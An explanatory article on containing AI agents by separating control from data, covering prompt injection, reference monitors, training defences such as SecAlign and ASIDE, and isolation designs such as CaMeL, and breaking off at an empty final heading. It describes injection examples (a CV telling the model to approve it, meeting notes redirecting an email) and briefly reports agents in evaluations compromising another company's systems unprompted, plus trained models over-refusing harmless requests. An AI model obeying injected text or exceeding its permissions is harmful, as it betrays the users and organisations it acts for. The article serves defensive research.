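# Separating control from data planes to contain AI systems

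## Control and data planes, and why language models mix them

The control plane is the part of a computer system that decides what may happen and what happens next. It includes the system's rules, settings and credentials. The data plane carries and processes content under those decisions. The terms come from networking, and security researchers also use them for AI agents. In an agent, a program runs a language model in a loop and carries out the actions the model requests, such as searching the web, editing a file or sending an email. The model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, so it may follow instructions that a stranger has written into the material. Much of the work on containing agents tries to restore the separation between control and data somewhere in the system.

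### The planes in a router

Data crosses a network in packets, each with a destination address, and a router has to send each packet out on one of several links. The control plane computes a routing table in advance, which lists the link to use for each destination. It bases the table on the state of the router's own links, routes entered by an administrator, and messages exchanged with neighbouring routers. The data plane looks up each arriving packet in the table and forwards it or drops it.

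Suppose the table has one entry that sends packets for all addresses beginning 192.0.2 to link A, and another that sends packets for a block of sixteen of those addresses to link B. A packet for an address in that block leaves on link B, because the router uses the most specific matching entry. The lookup would give the same result whether the packet contained a personal letter or instructions for reconfiguring the router.

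The control plane still takes some input from outside. Messages from neighbouring routers arrive over the same cables as ordinary traffic, and they reach the route computation only because they have a fixed format and the router handles them separately. Even so, a neighbour that sends false routes can do harm.

Routers traditionally housed both planes in one box. Software-defined networking moves the control plane into a separate controller, a program that may run on another machine and that instructs many devices through a defined interface. *Software-Defined Networking (SDN)* (Haleplidis, Pentikousis and colleagues, 2015) describes this as a separation between a controlled entity and a controller. The benefits it names are less complexity and faster innovation, not security. But the separation also matters for security. In one common mode, a switch that receives a packet matching none of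 its rules queries the controller. The packet triggers the decision, but the controller makes it using its own rules.

Haleplidis and colleagues also describe a management plane, which configures and monitors the devices. For security, it makes sense to count this as part of the control plane, since changing a router's settings gives someone as much control over it as changing its routes.

### When control signals travel with content

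In the 1960s, the American telephone network routed calls using audible tones sent over the same line as callers' voices. The design relied on only telephone equipment producing those tones, but callers learned to produce them too and made calls without paying. *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024) recounts that AT&T could change the tones, complicate them or try to keep them secret, but could not fix the general problem while commands and voices shared a channel. From the 1970s, telephone companies solved this by introducing common-channel signalling, which carries call set-up messages on a separate link that callers cannot reach.

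Web applications had the same problem with databases. Many websites store their records in a database that accepts commands in a language called SQL. To look up a customer, a web application would insert whatever name a visitor had typed into a partly written SQL command and send the whole string to the database. A visitor could type SQL instead of a name and make the database run it, an attack called SQL injection that might let them read or alter every record.

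Prepared statements, or parameterised queries, prevent SQL injection by keeping the command and the values separate. The application first sends the command with blanks for the values. The database works out the command's structure before the values go in, so nothing in a value can change that structure. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C (2025) says this fixes the underlying confusion between commands and data. Developers were slow to adopt it. He puts the peak of SQL injection around 2010, when few sites had protected themselves. A decade of breaches led to better defaults, which have since made SQL injection rare.

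Computers keep program code and data in the same memory. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) gives this as the reason all major computer architectures are vulnerable to attacks that bring in code from outside and run it. These attacks break the assumption that a program will only execute bytes that its author put there as code. Modern processors and operating systems enforce W⊕X ("write xor execute"), a rule that a region of memory may be writable or executable, but not both. Whatever arrives from outside goes into writable memory, and the processor will not run it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, adds that the rule does not stop every related attack, because an attacker may still misuse legitimate code already in executable memory.

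Each of these remedies relies on something the content cannot alter, such as the link a signal arrived on or the mark the operating system put on a region of memory. None of them inspects the content itself. A separate signalling link works without anyone listening for suspicious tones, and a prepared statement works without a list of dangerous words.

### The agent loop

Consider an agent that sorts job applications. It can call a few tools, which are functions outside the model. One opens files, and another sends email. A run goes roughly like this.

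1. The software around the model assembles the context window, which is the text that the model receives at one time. It contains the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the tools, and the recruiter's request: score these CVs against our requirements and invite the suitable candidates.
2. The model produces a continuation of that text. If the continuation has a certain format, the software reads it as a tool call, for instance a call to open the first CV.
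3. The software executes the call, using whatever credentials it holds.
4. The software adds the result, here the text of the CV, to the context window and returns to step 2. The loop ends when the model produces an answer instead of a call.

The planes first merge in step 4. The CV is content, but it enters the same window as the recruiter's instructions, and the next tool call depends on everything in that window. The planes also merge in step 3 if the request is executed directly, because any correctly formatted text the model outputs is then a command. In *Separating Control and Data Planes for Safe Agentic Browsing*, Pupneja (2025) defines the control plane as the actions the agent can authorise and the data plane as the content it processes, and writes that current agents conflate the two. In one documented case, this led a browser agent to give away a user's two-factor authentication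 codes in response to text on a web page.

Prompt injection is text in the content an agent reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction. The term dates from 2022. In David C's example, a candidate's CV contains a sentence telling the model to approve the application, and the model approves it. The candidate didn't have to break into anything, because the company had asked for the CV and its own software approved the application using the company's permissions. Security engineers already had a term, "confused deputy", for a privileged program that an outsider can induce to misuse its privileges. David C argues that ordinary confused deputies can be repaired but that language models are "inherently confusable", and he advises organisations to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks instead of waiting for a fix.

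Language models have no equivalent of a prepared statement, partly because of how they work. A model processes its window as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. A database finishes parsing a command before it fills in the blanks, but a model has no such separate step. Developers do put markers around the untrusted parts of the window, but the markers are also tokens, and only a learned tendency makes the model treat the text inside them differently. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports that persistent attackers have consistently found ways past such markers, and conjectures that they always will as long as the defence sits inside the model. This has not been proved, and the paper lists a model that provably keeps instructions and data apart among the open research problems.

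Completely separating control from data would also make agents much less useful. A database never has a legitimate reason to treat a customer's name as an SQL command, but an agent reading the manual for an unfamiliar program should follow some of its instructions. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) compares this to programs that load new code while they run, which engineers still find very hard to secure. Even a model that could perfectly tell instructions from data would therefore need a rule for deciding which instructions to follow, and there is no agreed rule for agents.

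### Two separations

Separating the planes in an AI system can mean two things, which are easily confused. The first is separating instructions from content inside the model's input, so that the model acts on the recruiter's sentence and only scores the sentence in the CV. The second is separating the model from the machinery that authorises its actions, so that the model can only make requests and another component, preferably ordinary software with fixed rules, grants or refuses them.

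The two kinds of separation treat the model differently. Separating instructions from content treats the model as part of the control plane. The model reads the instructions and decides what happens next, and third-party text must not influence that decision. Separating the model from authorisation treats everything the model writes as data. *Bounded Agents* (2026) takes this second position quite strictly. It lists the model's outputs as untrusted, alongside retrieved documents, tool outputs and messages from other agents. In its design, natural language from any source counts as data and never as authorisation, which comes only from signed records that the infrastructure holds.

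Suppose, in the recruiting example, that the rules allow the agent to send invitations only to candidates whom a person has approved. If a CV misleads the model into requesting an invitation for an unapproved candidate, the check refuses the request and no email goes out. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* would count this as a success, since its definition of a security violation excludes prohibited actions that the system blocks before execution. But if the CV leads the model to award a score of nine out of ten, the check lets the score through because no rule forbids it. The same paper points out that separating instructions from content also leaves a gap, since false data can mislead an agent even when the model follows no outside instruction, for example by affecting the values it puts into a tool call.

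Most recent systems papers put more weight on authorisation. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) argues that a carefully designed agent may stay secure even though its model remains vulnerable. Some designs go further and separate planning from reading, so the planning component never sees untrusted text. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* likewise treats defences against prompt injection as useful but not robust enough to be the security boundary, and recommends checking tool use against policy outside the model.

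### The component that checks

The idea of a check that programs cannot get around is about half a century old. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Guarding the machine against outsiders was no help, because the person to worry about already had legitimate access. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, described a reference monitor for this purpose. It is a component that compares every reference a program makes to other programs, data or devices with a list of what that user or program may do. One can picture the list as a table, with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and the permitted operations in the cells. Anderson set three requirements for any implementation:

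- nobody can tamper with it;
- it runs on every request;
- it is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson applied these demanding requirements to a Honeywell computer then in use, whose hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. The operating system mostly ran with that confinement switched off, even when working on behalf of a user, so the check did not run on every request. Nor could the operating system itself serve as the reference monitor, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to verify.

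The trusted computing base is the set of components that must work correctly for the security policy to hold, whether or not they deserve trust. For agents, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* puts the host operating system, the isolation mechanisms, the policy and the reference monitor in the trusted computing base, and keeps the model out. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* observes that in many existing systems the model is nevertheless a central part of it, although the model's behaviour is probabilistic and often hard to interpret. A model becomes part of the trusted computing base when software executes its tool calls unchecked, even if nobody decided to trust it. Anderson held that any program exempt from checking becomes part of the security apparatus and must meet the same requirements, including complete analysis and testing. A large language model plainly fails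 that requirement, and so does a second language model used to check the first.

Complete mediation is one of eight design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), which offers them as warnings more than as absolute rules. It means that "every access to every object must be checked for authority", including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Saltzer and Schroeder are suspicious of systems that save time by remembering an earlier approval, because the permission may have changed since. In an agent, complete mediation has to cover file access, commands, network traffic and anything the agent saves for later. The checks can be split among several checkpoints, provided that together they cover every access.

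Least privilege means that every program and user has only the permissions the job requires. The recruiting agent, for example, needs access to the folder of applications but not to the payroll. Saltzer and Schroeder justify the principle mainly on the grounds that it limits the damage from accidents and errors, but also because it leaves fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege. The principle is harder to apply to an agent than to a phone app. An app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions in advance, but an agent is given its task in a sentence or two, and the task may change as it works.

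### Where unwanted actions come from

An agent may do something its owners do not want because of outside text, misuse by a user, or the model's own conduct. The CV is an example of outside text, and the literature on prompt injection is mostly about cases like it. An employee might misuse the agent by asking it for colleagues' salaries. Anderson worried about such users, and Saltzer and Schroeder thought the biggest complication of shared computers was that an intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user. The model's own conduct includes both plain mistakes and the pursuit of an aim that nobody gave it.

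Separating instructions from content helps only with outside text. If an employee asks the agent for a salary file they aren't allowed to see, the request comes through the proper channel, so a model that distinguishes instructions from data perfectly will still carry it out. The separation also doesn't help when a model goes wrong unprompted, because the model isn't following outside text. A reference monitor works the same way in all three cases. If the policy forbids the agent to read the file for this employee, the read fails, whatever led to the request. But the policy must cover the action, and to prevent misuse by a user, it must be one the user can't rewrite.

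The requirements in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* apply whether a prohibited action comes from outside manipulation, model error or misaligned objectives. The paper even treats the model as a potential attacker of the trusted computing base, much as an operating system must cope with a hostile program. It cites a case in which agents in internal evaluations at OpenAI, running with some safeguards switched off, compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without direction from an external attacker.

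## Training a model to tell instructions from data

The recruiting agent would be safer if its model ignored the command in the CV to approve the application. This requires marking which parts of the context window are instructions and which are content, and training the model to act on the marks. The marking is easier, because the software that assembles the window can usually track where each piece came from.

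### A score for separation

Until 2024 researchers had no agreed way to measure how well a model keeps instructions and data apart. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, proposed one. They treat a model g as a function that takes two inputs, an instruction and some data, and returns a probability for every possible output. They then take a task s, a piece of data d and a probe x, which is a short request unrelated to the task. The separation score is the average difference between the model's outputs when the probe is in the data and when it is in the instruction:

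sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]

D measures how far apart two probability distributions are, the plus sign joins two pieces of text, and E averages over tasks, data and probes. A model that joined its two inputs into one text would score zero, because it would receive the same text in both cases. A model that never treats data as instructions should score high, because it would answer the probe only when it appears in the instructions.

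Nobody can compute this exactly for a real model, because it has too many possible outputs. Zverev and colleagues therefore look for a "witness", a word that should appear only if the model answers the probe. In one test item, the task is to judge whether a text about a product launch is positive or negative, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called, so the witness is "murder". The practical score is based only on items where the witness appears when the probe is in the instruction. It is the share of those items where the witness does not appear when the probe is in the data. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 probes placed in the instruction, and still answers 600 of those 800 when they move to the data. Its separation score is 200/800, or 25%. Its utility score, the share of probes it answers when they are in the instruction, is 80%.

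On 9,160 such items, nine models available in early 2024 scored between 13.3% (Microsoft's Phi-3) and 73.2% (Google's Gemma-2B). More able models did no better. GPT-4 scored 20.8% and the older GPT-3.5 scored 56.6%, perhaps because a stronger model can do both the task and the probe. Telling GPT-4 which block to obey raised its score to 95.3%, but it had also helped to write the test items, and it still answered hundreds of probes that it should have ignored. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples, raised the average score of the seven open models from 37.5% to 95.5% but cut their average utility from 67.8% to 50%.

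The probes in this test are harmless, and nobody is trying to deceive the model. A model that scores low confuses instructions with data even without an attacker, but a high score is only weak evidence that a model would resist one.

### Ranking the sources of text

Special tokens already divide a chat model's input into the developer's system message, the user's messages, the model's own replies and tool results. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, ranks these parts by priority, with the developer first, then the user, and tool results last. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it fits with the higher-ranked ones and otherwise ignore it or refuse. For instance, a car-sales chatbot should switch to Spanish when a customer asks, but should not agree to become a gardening adviser.

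This approach changes the training but keeps the input format the same. For compatible instructions, the researchers split a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into pieces, placed them at different ranks, and trained the model to answer the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they mostly trained it to give the answer it would have given without the lower-ranked text. To get realistic examples for web browsing, they trained a second model to write injections and rewarded it when an injection confused the first model.

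Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo this way. Robustness rose by up to 63% on the main tests, and by up to 34% on types of attack left out of the training data. Training also worked much better than writing the order of priority into the system message. However, the trained model more often refused harmless requests that looked like attacks. Wallace and colleagues expected powerful attacks to keep succeeding.

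*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) refines the earlier ranking by training a model on five levels of priority and penalising violations by severity. Overriding a platform's safety rule therefore incurs a larger penalty than overriding a low-ranked instruction.

### Structured queries and preference pairs

Labels are of little use if an outsider can forge them. To prevent forgery, *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) has the application hand over its prompt and its data separately. Ordinary software, called the front end, joins them with reserved tokens and deletes anything in the data that would turn into one of those tokens, repeating the deletion until nothing is left to remove. This resembles a prepared statement, since no data can produce a genuine marker. But unlike a database's parser, which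 is built to respect the boundary, the model has to learn to respect it.

The model learns this distinction from a modified version of a standard training set. About half of the examples are unchanged. Most of the rest have an instruction from another example inserted into the data, but keep the answer to the original prompt as the correct output. Hand-written attacks succeeded at most 2% of the time against versions of Llama-7B and Mistral-7B trained this way, whereas some of those attacks had succeeded 96% of the time against the unprotected versions. The models' general usefulness barely changed. But attacks optimised by computer against the specific model still succeeded 58% of the time on Llama, down from 97%.

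SecAlign, from an overlapping team, is an attempt to close that gap. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, trace the weakness to what StruQ's training rewards. For an input x containing an injection, let y₊ be the answer to the real instruction and y₋ the answer to the injected one. StruQ minimises

−log p(y₊ | x)

which only makes the right answer more likely. In a classifier with two possible outputs, that would automatically make the wrong one less likely. A language model has an astronomical number of possible outputs, so raising the probability of one has little effect on the probability of another. SecAlign therefore trains on both answers at once, using a method called direct preference optimisation. It minimises

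−log σ( β log[π(y₊ | x) / π₀(y₊ | x)] − β log[π(y₋ | x) / π₀(y₋ | x)] )

π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy made before training, β is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the model favours y₊ over y₋ by a wider margin than the frozen copy does. The data needs no hand labelling, because each injected instruction comes from another training example that already has its own answer. On two 7–8-billion-parameter models, the strongest attacks succeeded 1% and 8% of the time, compared with 27% and 45% with StruQ.

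Chen and colleagues found that SecAlign did not make models less useful, but they tested this on single requests. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) applied SecAlign to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with tools, and the share of agent tasks the model completed fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. The training examples had always put the injected instruction at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whichever instruction came last. In an agent's context window, the last instruction is often the user's request, so the model sometimes returned nothing.

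Meta-SecAlign instead puts about half of the injections at the start of the data, and uses the model's own earlier answers as training targets in place of an outdated model's. Either change alone left task completion at 15.5%, but together they raised it to 84.5%, which is higher than the unprotected model's figure for reasons the researchers cannot fully explain. SecAlign illustrates a general difficulty with training a model to separate instructions from data. Its training examples fitted both "ignore instructions in the data" and "ignore the last instruction", and its test results did not show which rule the model had learned.

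### A mark inside the network

A model first turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The word "approve" normally gets the same embedding whether it comes from the recruiter or from a CV, so the model has to infer the source from context. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) instead marks the difference in the embedding itself. The software splits each data token's embedding into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). It leaves instruction tokens unchanged. The rotation is fixed and adds no parameters, and a delimiter written into a document cannot undo it because the software applies it according to where the text came from.

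The researchers then fine-tuned the models on ordinary instructions that included no attacks. Separation scores were 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points higher than for versions of the same models that had only delimiters and a written explanation. The average attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of injection tests and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. On one test, however, Llama 2 7B did slightly worse with ASIDE than without it. An earlier method that adds a learned offset to data embeddings did not consistently improve results.

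To check that the rotation was responsible, Zverev and colleagues took a finished ASIDE model and gave the injected text unrotated embeddings. The model then followed the injection almost twice as often. A simple classifier could also tell instruction tokens from data tokens perfectly, using only the model's first-layer activations. The model still obeys some injections even though it has this information from the start, so better labelling cannot fix those failures. Zverev and colleagues tested only single exchanges, with models of up to 13 billion parameters, and left longer agent runs for later work.

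### How well trained models resist attack

A 2026 revision of the Meta-SecAlign paper tests commercial models. The table compares them with three versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The last column shows results for the crow-style probes, strengthened with several attack techniques.

| Model | Agent tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded in agent tasks | Attacks that succeeded with unrelated probes |
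|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, unprotected | 59.8% | 14.7% | 99.7% |
| The same with SecAlign | 6.2% | 0% | 12.4% |
| The same with Meta-SecAlign | 84.5% | 1.9% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5 | 80.4% | 0.2% | 52.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.8% | 2.3% | 74.6% |

The commercial figures aren't directly comparable with the others, because they include whatever other protections the companies run. Still, the last two columns differ sharply for GPT-5, which almost never let an injection take over an agent task but answered more than half of the stray questions. One possible explanation is that OpenAI trained it to avoid actions that look like attacks rather than to disregard instructions in data. If so, its low rate on agent tasks may not carry over to attacks that look harmless.

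None of the attacks in the table adapts to the model it targets. When Chen and colleagues optimised attacks against the Llama models, the attacks succeeded 47.1% of the time against the one with Meta-SecAlign. Adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises to beat a particular defence, have defeated many published defences.

In May 2026, *How we contain Claude across products*, by Claude's developer Anthropic, reported results for Claude Opus 4.7 on a test from the security company Gray Swan. Attacks succeeded roughly 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and around 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. Anthropic has since released newer models.

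If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. The measured figure is lower. Rounding may be enough to explain the difference, since a true rate of 0.06% would give 5.8%. The attempts are also unlikely to be independent. Suppose that 7% of the test scenarios are vulnerable, with a 1-in-70 chance per attempt, and that the rest never fail. The average for a single attempt is still 0.1%, but after 100 attempts only about 5.3% of scenarios have failed, because most of the attempts went into scenarios where they could not work. Adaptation would raise the figure, since an attacker who learns from failures should do better on later attempts. The published figures are not enough to determine how much each of these contributes.

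Even a failure rate of 0.1%, which would be excellent for a spam filter, does not provide a security boundary, because the attacker chooses how often to try. At that rate, someone who plants text in 10,000 documents could expect about ten successes, and a single one may be enough to leak a password. The rate is also an average over one collection of attacks, so it does not limit how often other attacks might succeed. By contrast, a reference monitor that correctly forbids an action blocks it on every attempt.

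### What training can and cannot do

The best argument for training is that it works where nobody can write a rule, as with the score the recruiting agent gives a CV. Training can also help a model judge instructions in context. When Chen and colleagues asked models to rephrase commands without carrying them out, the Meta-SecAlign model did so 78.9% of the time and the unprotected model 19.8%. A trained model costs nothing extra to run, and it can leave fewer bad requests for other defences to catch.

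A second argument is that deciding which instructions in a manual or on a web page an agent should follow requires understanding the text. This is true, but the published methods mostly avoid the problem. Wallace and colleagues describe an ideal model that follows helpful instructions on a web page, but they train theirs to ignore every instruction it encounters while browsing. Meta-SecAlign and ASIDE both assume that another part of the system has already decided which text to trust.

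The same assumption means that training offers little protection when an attacker's words arrive in a trusted role. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude harmful instructions as if they were the employee's own. Claude carried them out in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concludes that defences in the model are not enough on their own, because they influence what an agent tends to do but do not limit what it is able to do.

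Whether better training will eventually be enough is an open question. The SecAlign paper saw its results as a hint that secure language models may be possible, even though researchers had struggled for years to protect image classifiers from deliberately misleading inputs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* draws the opposite lesson from the same history, in which attackers kept getting past defences built into the classifier. The evidence so far favours the second view, and the Meta-SecAlign paper, which shares several authors with SecAlign, says that prompt injection "is not solved". Zverev and colleagues suggest pairing ASIDE with systems such as CaMeL, which work outside the model to restrict how untrusted text can influence an agent's actions.

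## Keeping untrusted text away from the component that plans

The model in the recruiting agent reads the CVs while deciding what to do next, however well it is trained. Another approach is to have one component choose the actions without seeing any CVs, and a separate component read the CVs. A sentence hidden in a CV may still mislead the component that reads it, but that component has no tools to misuse.

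### Two models and a controller

The basic design comes from Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term prompt injection. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) describes an assistant with three parts. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools. A quarantined model handles untrusted text and has no tools, and the design assumes it may go wrong at any moment. The controller is ordinary software that runs the tools and stores the results under names such as $VAR1.

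Suppose the user asks for a summary of their latest email.

1. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the email and store it as $VAR1.
2. The controller does so and reports that the step is complete, without showing the privileged model any of the text.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1. The controller inserts the email into a prompt for the quarantined model and stores the answer as $VAR2.
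4. The privileged model asks the controller to display $VAR2, and the summary appears on the user's screen.

The privileged model has handled only variable names. If the email contains a command to delete the inbox, the quarantined model may obey it, but it can only write a bad summary. Willison allows one exception to the rule that the quarantined model's output never reaches the privileged model. If the quarantined model picks from a fixed list, such as "urgent" or "not urgent", the controller can check that the answer is on the list and pass it to the privileged model.

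Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model defeats the protection. It also trusts all the user's input, including text that somebody has persuaded the user to paste in.

### Six ways to restrict an agent

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* lists the two-model design as one of six patterns. All six follow the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. As a result, each pattern rules out some tasks.

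| Pattern | What it isolates | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Any task outside the list, and any response to a result |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading anything untrusted | Changing the plan later; untrusted text can still alter what goes into a call |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Free-form findings, and tasks that require reading documents together |
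| Two models | The planning model handles untrusted results only by name | Planning that depends on what those results contain |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program before any untrusted text arrives | Steps that the program did not foresee; untrusted text can still alter what goes into a call |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request from the context window before the model writes its reply | Replies that depend on the details of the request |

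Unlike most of the other defences, context minimisation addresses attacks by the user. For example, a customer might try to persuade a sales chatbot to give a large discount. If the chatbot turns the request into a database query and then removes the customer's words from its context, those words cannot affect the quote.

The map-reduce pattern suits the recruiting agent. A separate, isolated model reads each CV and returns a score, and ordinary software ranks the scores. A dishonest applicant can use a CV to raise their own score, but not to lower a rival's or trigger an email. *Design Patterns* makes a similar point about an agent that looks for invoices. An attacker can get a malicious file counted as an invoice, but could have achieved the same by submitting a real invoice.

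### How CaMeL runs a request

The two-model pattern stops an attacker from choosing the agent's actions, but not from choosing the values that go into them. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, identified this gap and introduced a system called CaMeL to close it. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), Willison accepted the criticism and called CaMeL the first defence he had seen that claimed strong guarantees.

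In CaMeL, the privileged model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes its plan as a program in a restricted version of Python. CaMeL uses Python because language models already write it well. The restricted version leaves out features such as open-ended loops, which would make a program hard to analyse. The model has to write code that handles each tool's output before seeing any, so the tool descriptions must also state the exact format of that output.

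A custom interpreter then runs the program one operation at a time and makes the tool calls. To get information from untrusted text, the program calls the quarantined model like any other function, giving it a question, the text and the type of answer required, such as an email address. The interpreter stores the answer in a variable and never passes its value to the privileged model.

The interpreter also attaches a label to every value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the label's two parts. *Sources* record where the value came from, and *readers* record who may see it. For example, the readers of a calendar event might be the user and the people invited. The event's description may count as trusted if the user wrote it and untrusted if someone else did. When the program computes one value from others, the interpreter tracks the connection, so an address extracted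 from an untrusted email is untrusted too. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities, a word that has a different meaning in operating systems.

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs that tool's policy, a short Python function that doesn't use a language model. The function receives the proposed call, its arguments and their labels, and returns either "allowed" or "denied" with a reason. One policy for a simulated bank allows a password change only if the new password came from a trusted source.

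### Sending Bob his document

The CaMeL paper's main example is a user who asks the agent to send Bob the document he asked for in their last meeting, and adds that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. A simplified plan would look like this:

```
notes    = find_notes("last meeting")
address  = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's email address?", notes, Email)
name     = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes, Text)
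document = fetch_file(name)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

For example, a policy for sending email might require the recipient's address to be in the user's contacts and the recipient to have permission to read the attachment. If either condition fails, the interpreter stops and asks the user.

If nobody has tampered with the notes, the quarantined model extracts Bob's address and the name of a budget file from them. The interpreter fetches the file, which only the user and Bob are allowed to read. Because Bob is in the contacts and is allowed to read the file, the policy permits the email and it is sent.

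Now suppose somebody has added text to the notes to make the agent use a different address. The quarantined model follows the added text and returns a stranger's address, which has the required type because it is a valid email address. The interpreter continues and fetches the budget file as before. Before making the last call, it runs the policy check, which fails because the stranger is neither in the contacts nor among the file's readers. The interpreter doesn't send the file, and it asks the user about the address, which they don't recognise.

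Fixing the plan in advance would not have prevented this. The program makes the same calls in the same order in both runs. The attacker changed only the value of `address`, which the plan could not specify because the user had asked the agent to look it up. Without labels, the two-model pattern would have sent the file to the stranger.

Checking only where the address came from would not have been enough either. The true address and the false one both came from the notes, so the policy would have had to allow both or block both. It could distinguish them because it checked the user's contacts and the file's list of readers, which the attacker could not edit. If Bob were a new client who appeared on neither list, the policy would block the legitimate email too, and the user would have to decide whether to send it.

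### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test such systems on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that simulates an office, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. It has 97 harmless tasks, such as paying a bill described in a file, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing each task with each attacker goal in the same setting gives 629 attack cases, and a later version has 949. Ordinary code decides whether a task or an attack has succeeded, mostly by inspecting the simulated accounts and files afterwards, because a language model acting as judge might fall for the same injection as the agent.

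In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) compared several defences using GPT-4o. The undefended agent completed 83.0% of the harmless tasks, compared with 53.6% for CaMeL, a published figure they used because they could not fully reproduce CaMeL's results. Under attack, the undefended agent completed 50.0% of tasks and 57.7% of attacks succeeded, while CaMeL completed 54.5% of tasks and no attack succeeded. For the median task, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens.

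Later reruns of CaMeL also found strong security, but its usefulness varied widely. *SecureClaw* (2026), which adapted CaMeL's released code, reports that none of the 629 attacks succeeded but that CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran it with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, it completed 49 of 97. The policies blocked another 26, and the remaining 22 failed because the plan did not do what the user wanted.

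Planning in advance can cause some tasks to fail, and security policies can block others. Newer models seem to reduce only the first kind of failure. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, measured the effect of planning in advance by running CaMeL with its policies switched off. On a set of industrial tasks that several agents share, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, measured the effect of the policies on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Without policies, CaMeL completed 66.7% of the harmless runs with GPT-5.2 and 70.8% with MiMo-v2.5. With policies, it completed 37.5% with either model. A better planner cannot do much about this, because paying a bill described in a file means acting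 on untrusted text, which the policies exist to stop.

The results also show how much of the security comes from each part of CaMeL. Garby and colleagues found that in 97 of the 144 banking attack cases, the attack needed tool calls that would never appear in a plan for the user's task, so planning before reading is generally enough to defeat it. In the other 47, the plan contained calls that the attacker could use. With policies off, a few attacks got through, including three of 141 runs of these 47 cases with MiMo-v2.5. With policies on, CaMeL blocked the attack in every run that finished.

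A perfect score on AgentDojo is weak evidence on its own. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also reached 0% attack success by having a language model remove suspicious text from tool results, and their agent still completed 74.1% of the harmless tasks. They take this to mean that the benchmark's attacks are too weak. Their filter depends on a model recognising each attack, so a better-disguised one might get past it. A better reason to prefer CaMeL than its score is that such an attack, even if it fooled the quarantined model, would not add a tool call to the plan or change a label.

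CaMeL is also slow. *ToolFence* (2026) attributes this to writing the program, rewriting it after errors, and making extra calls to the quarantined model. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, estimate that checking ten emails could take more than ten seconds at GPT-4's speed. They propose reusing plans for common requests and replacing the quarantined model with ordinary parsing code where the data has a fixed format. They report that these two changes together cut tokens and waiting time by up to half in internal tests, which they don't describe. They also suggest saving calls by sending many texts to the quarantined model in one prompt, but one malicious receipt in a batch of 100 could then affect the answers about the other 99. The map-reduce pattern is designed to prevent this.

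### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

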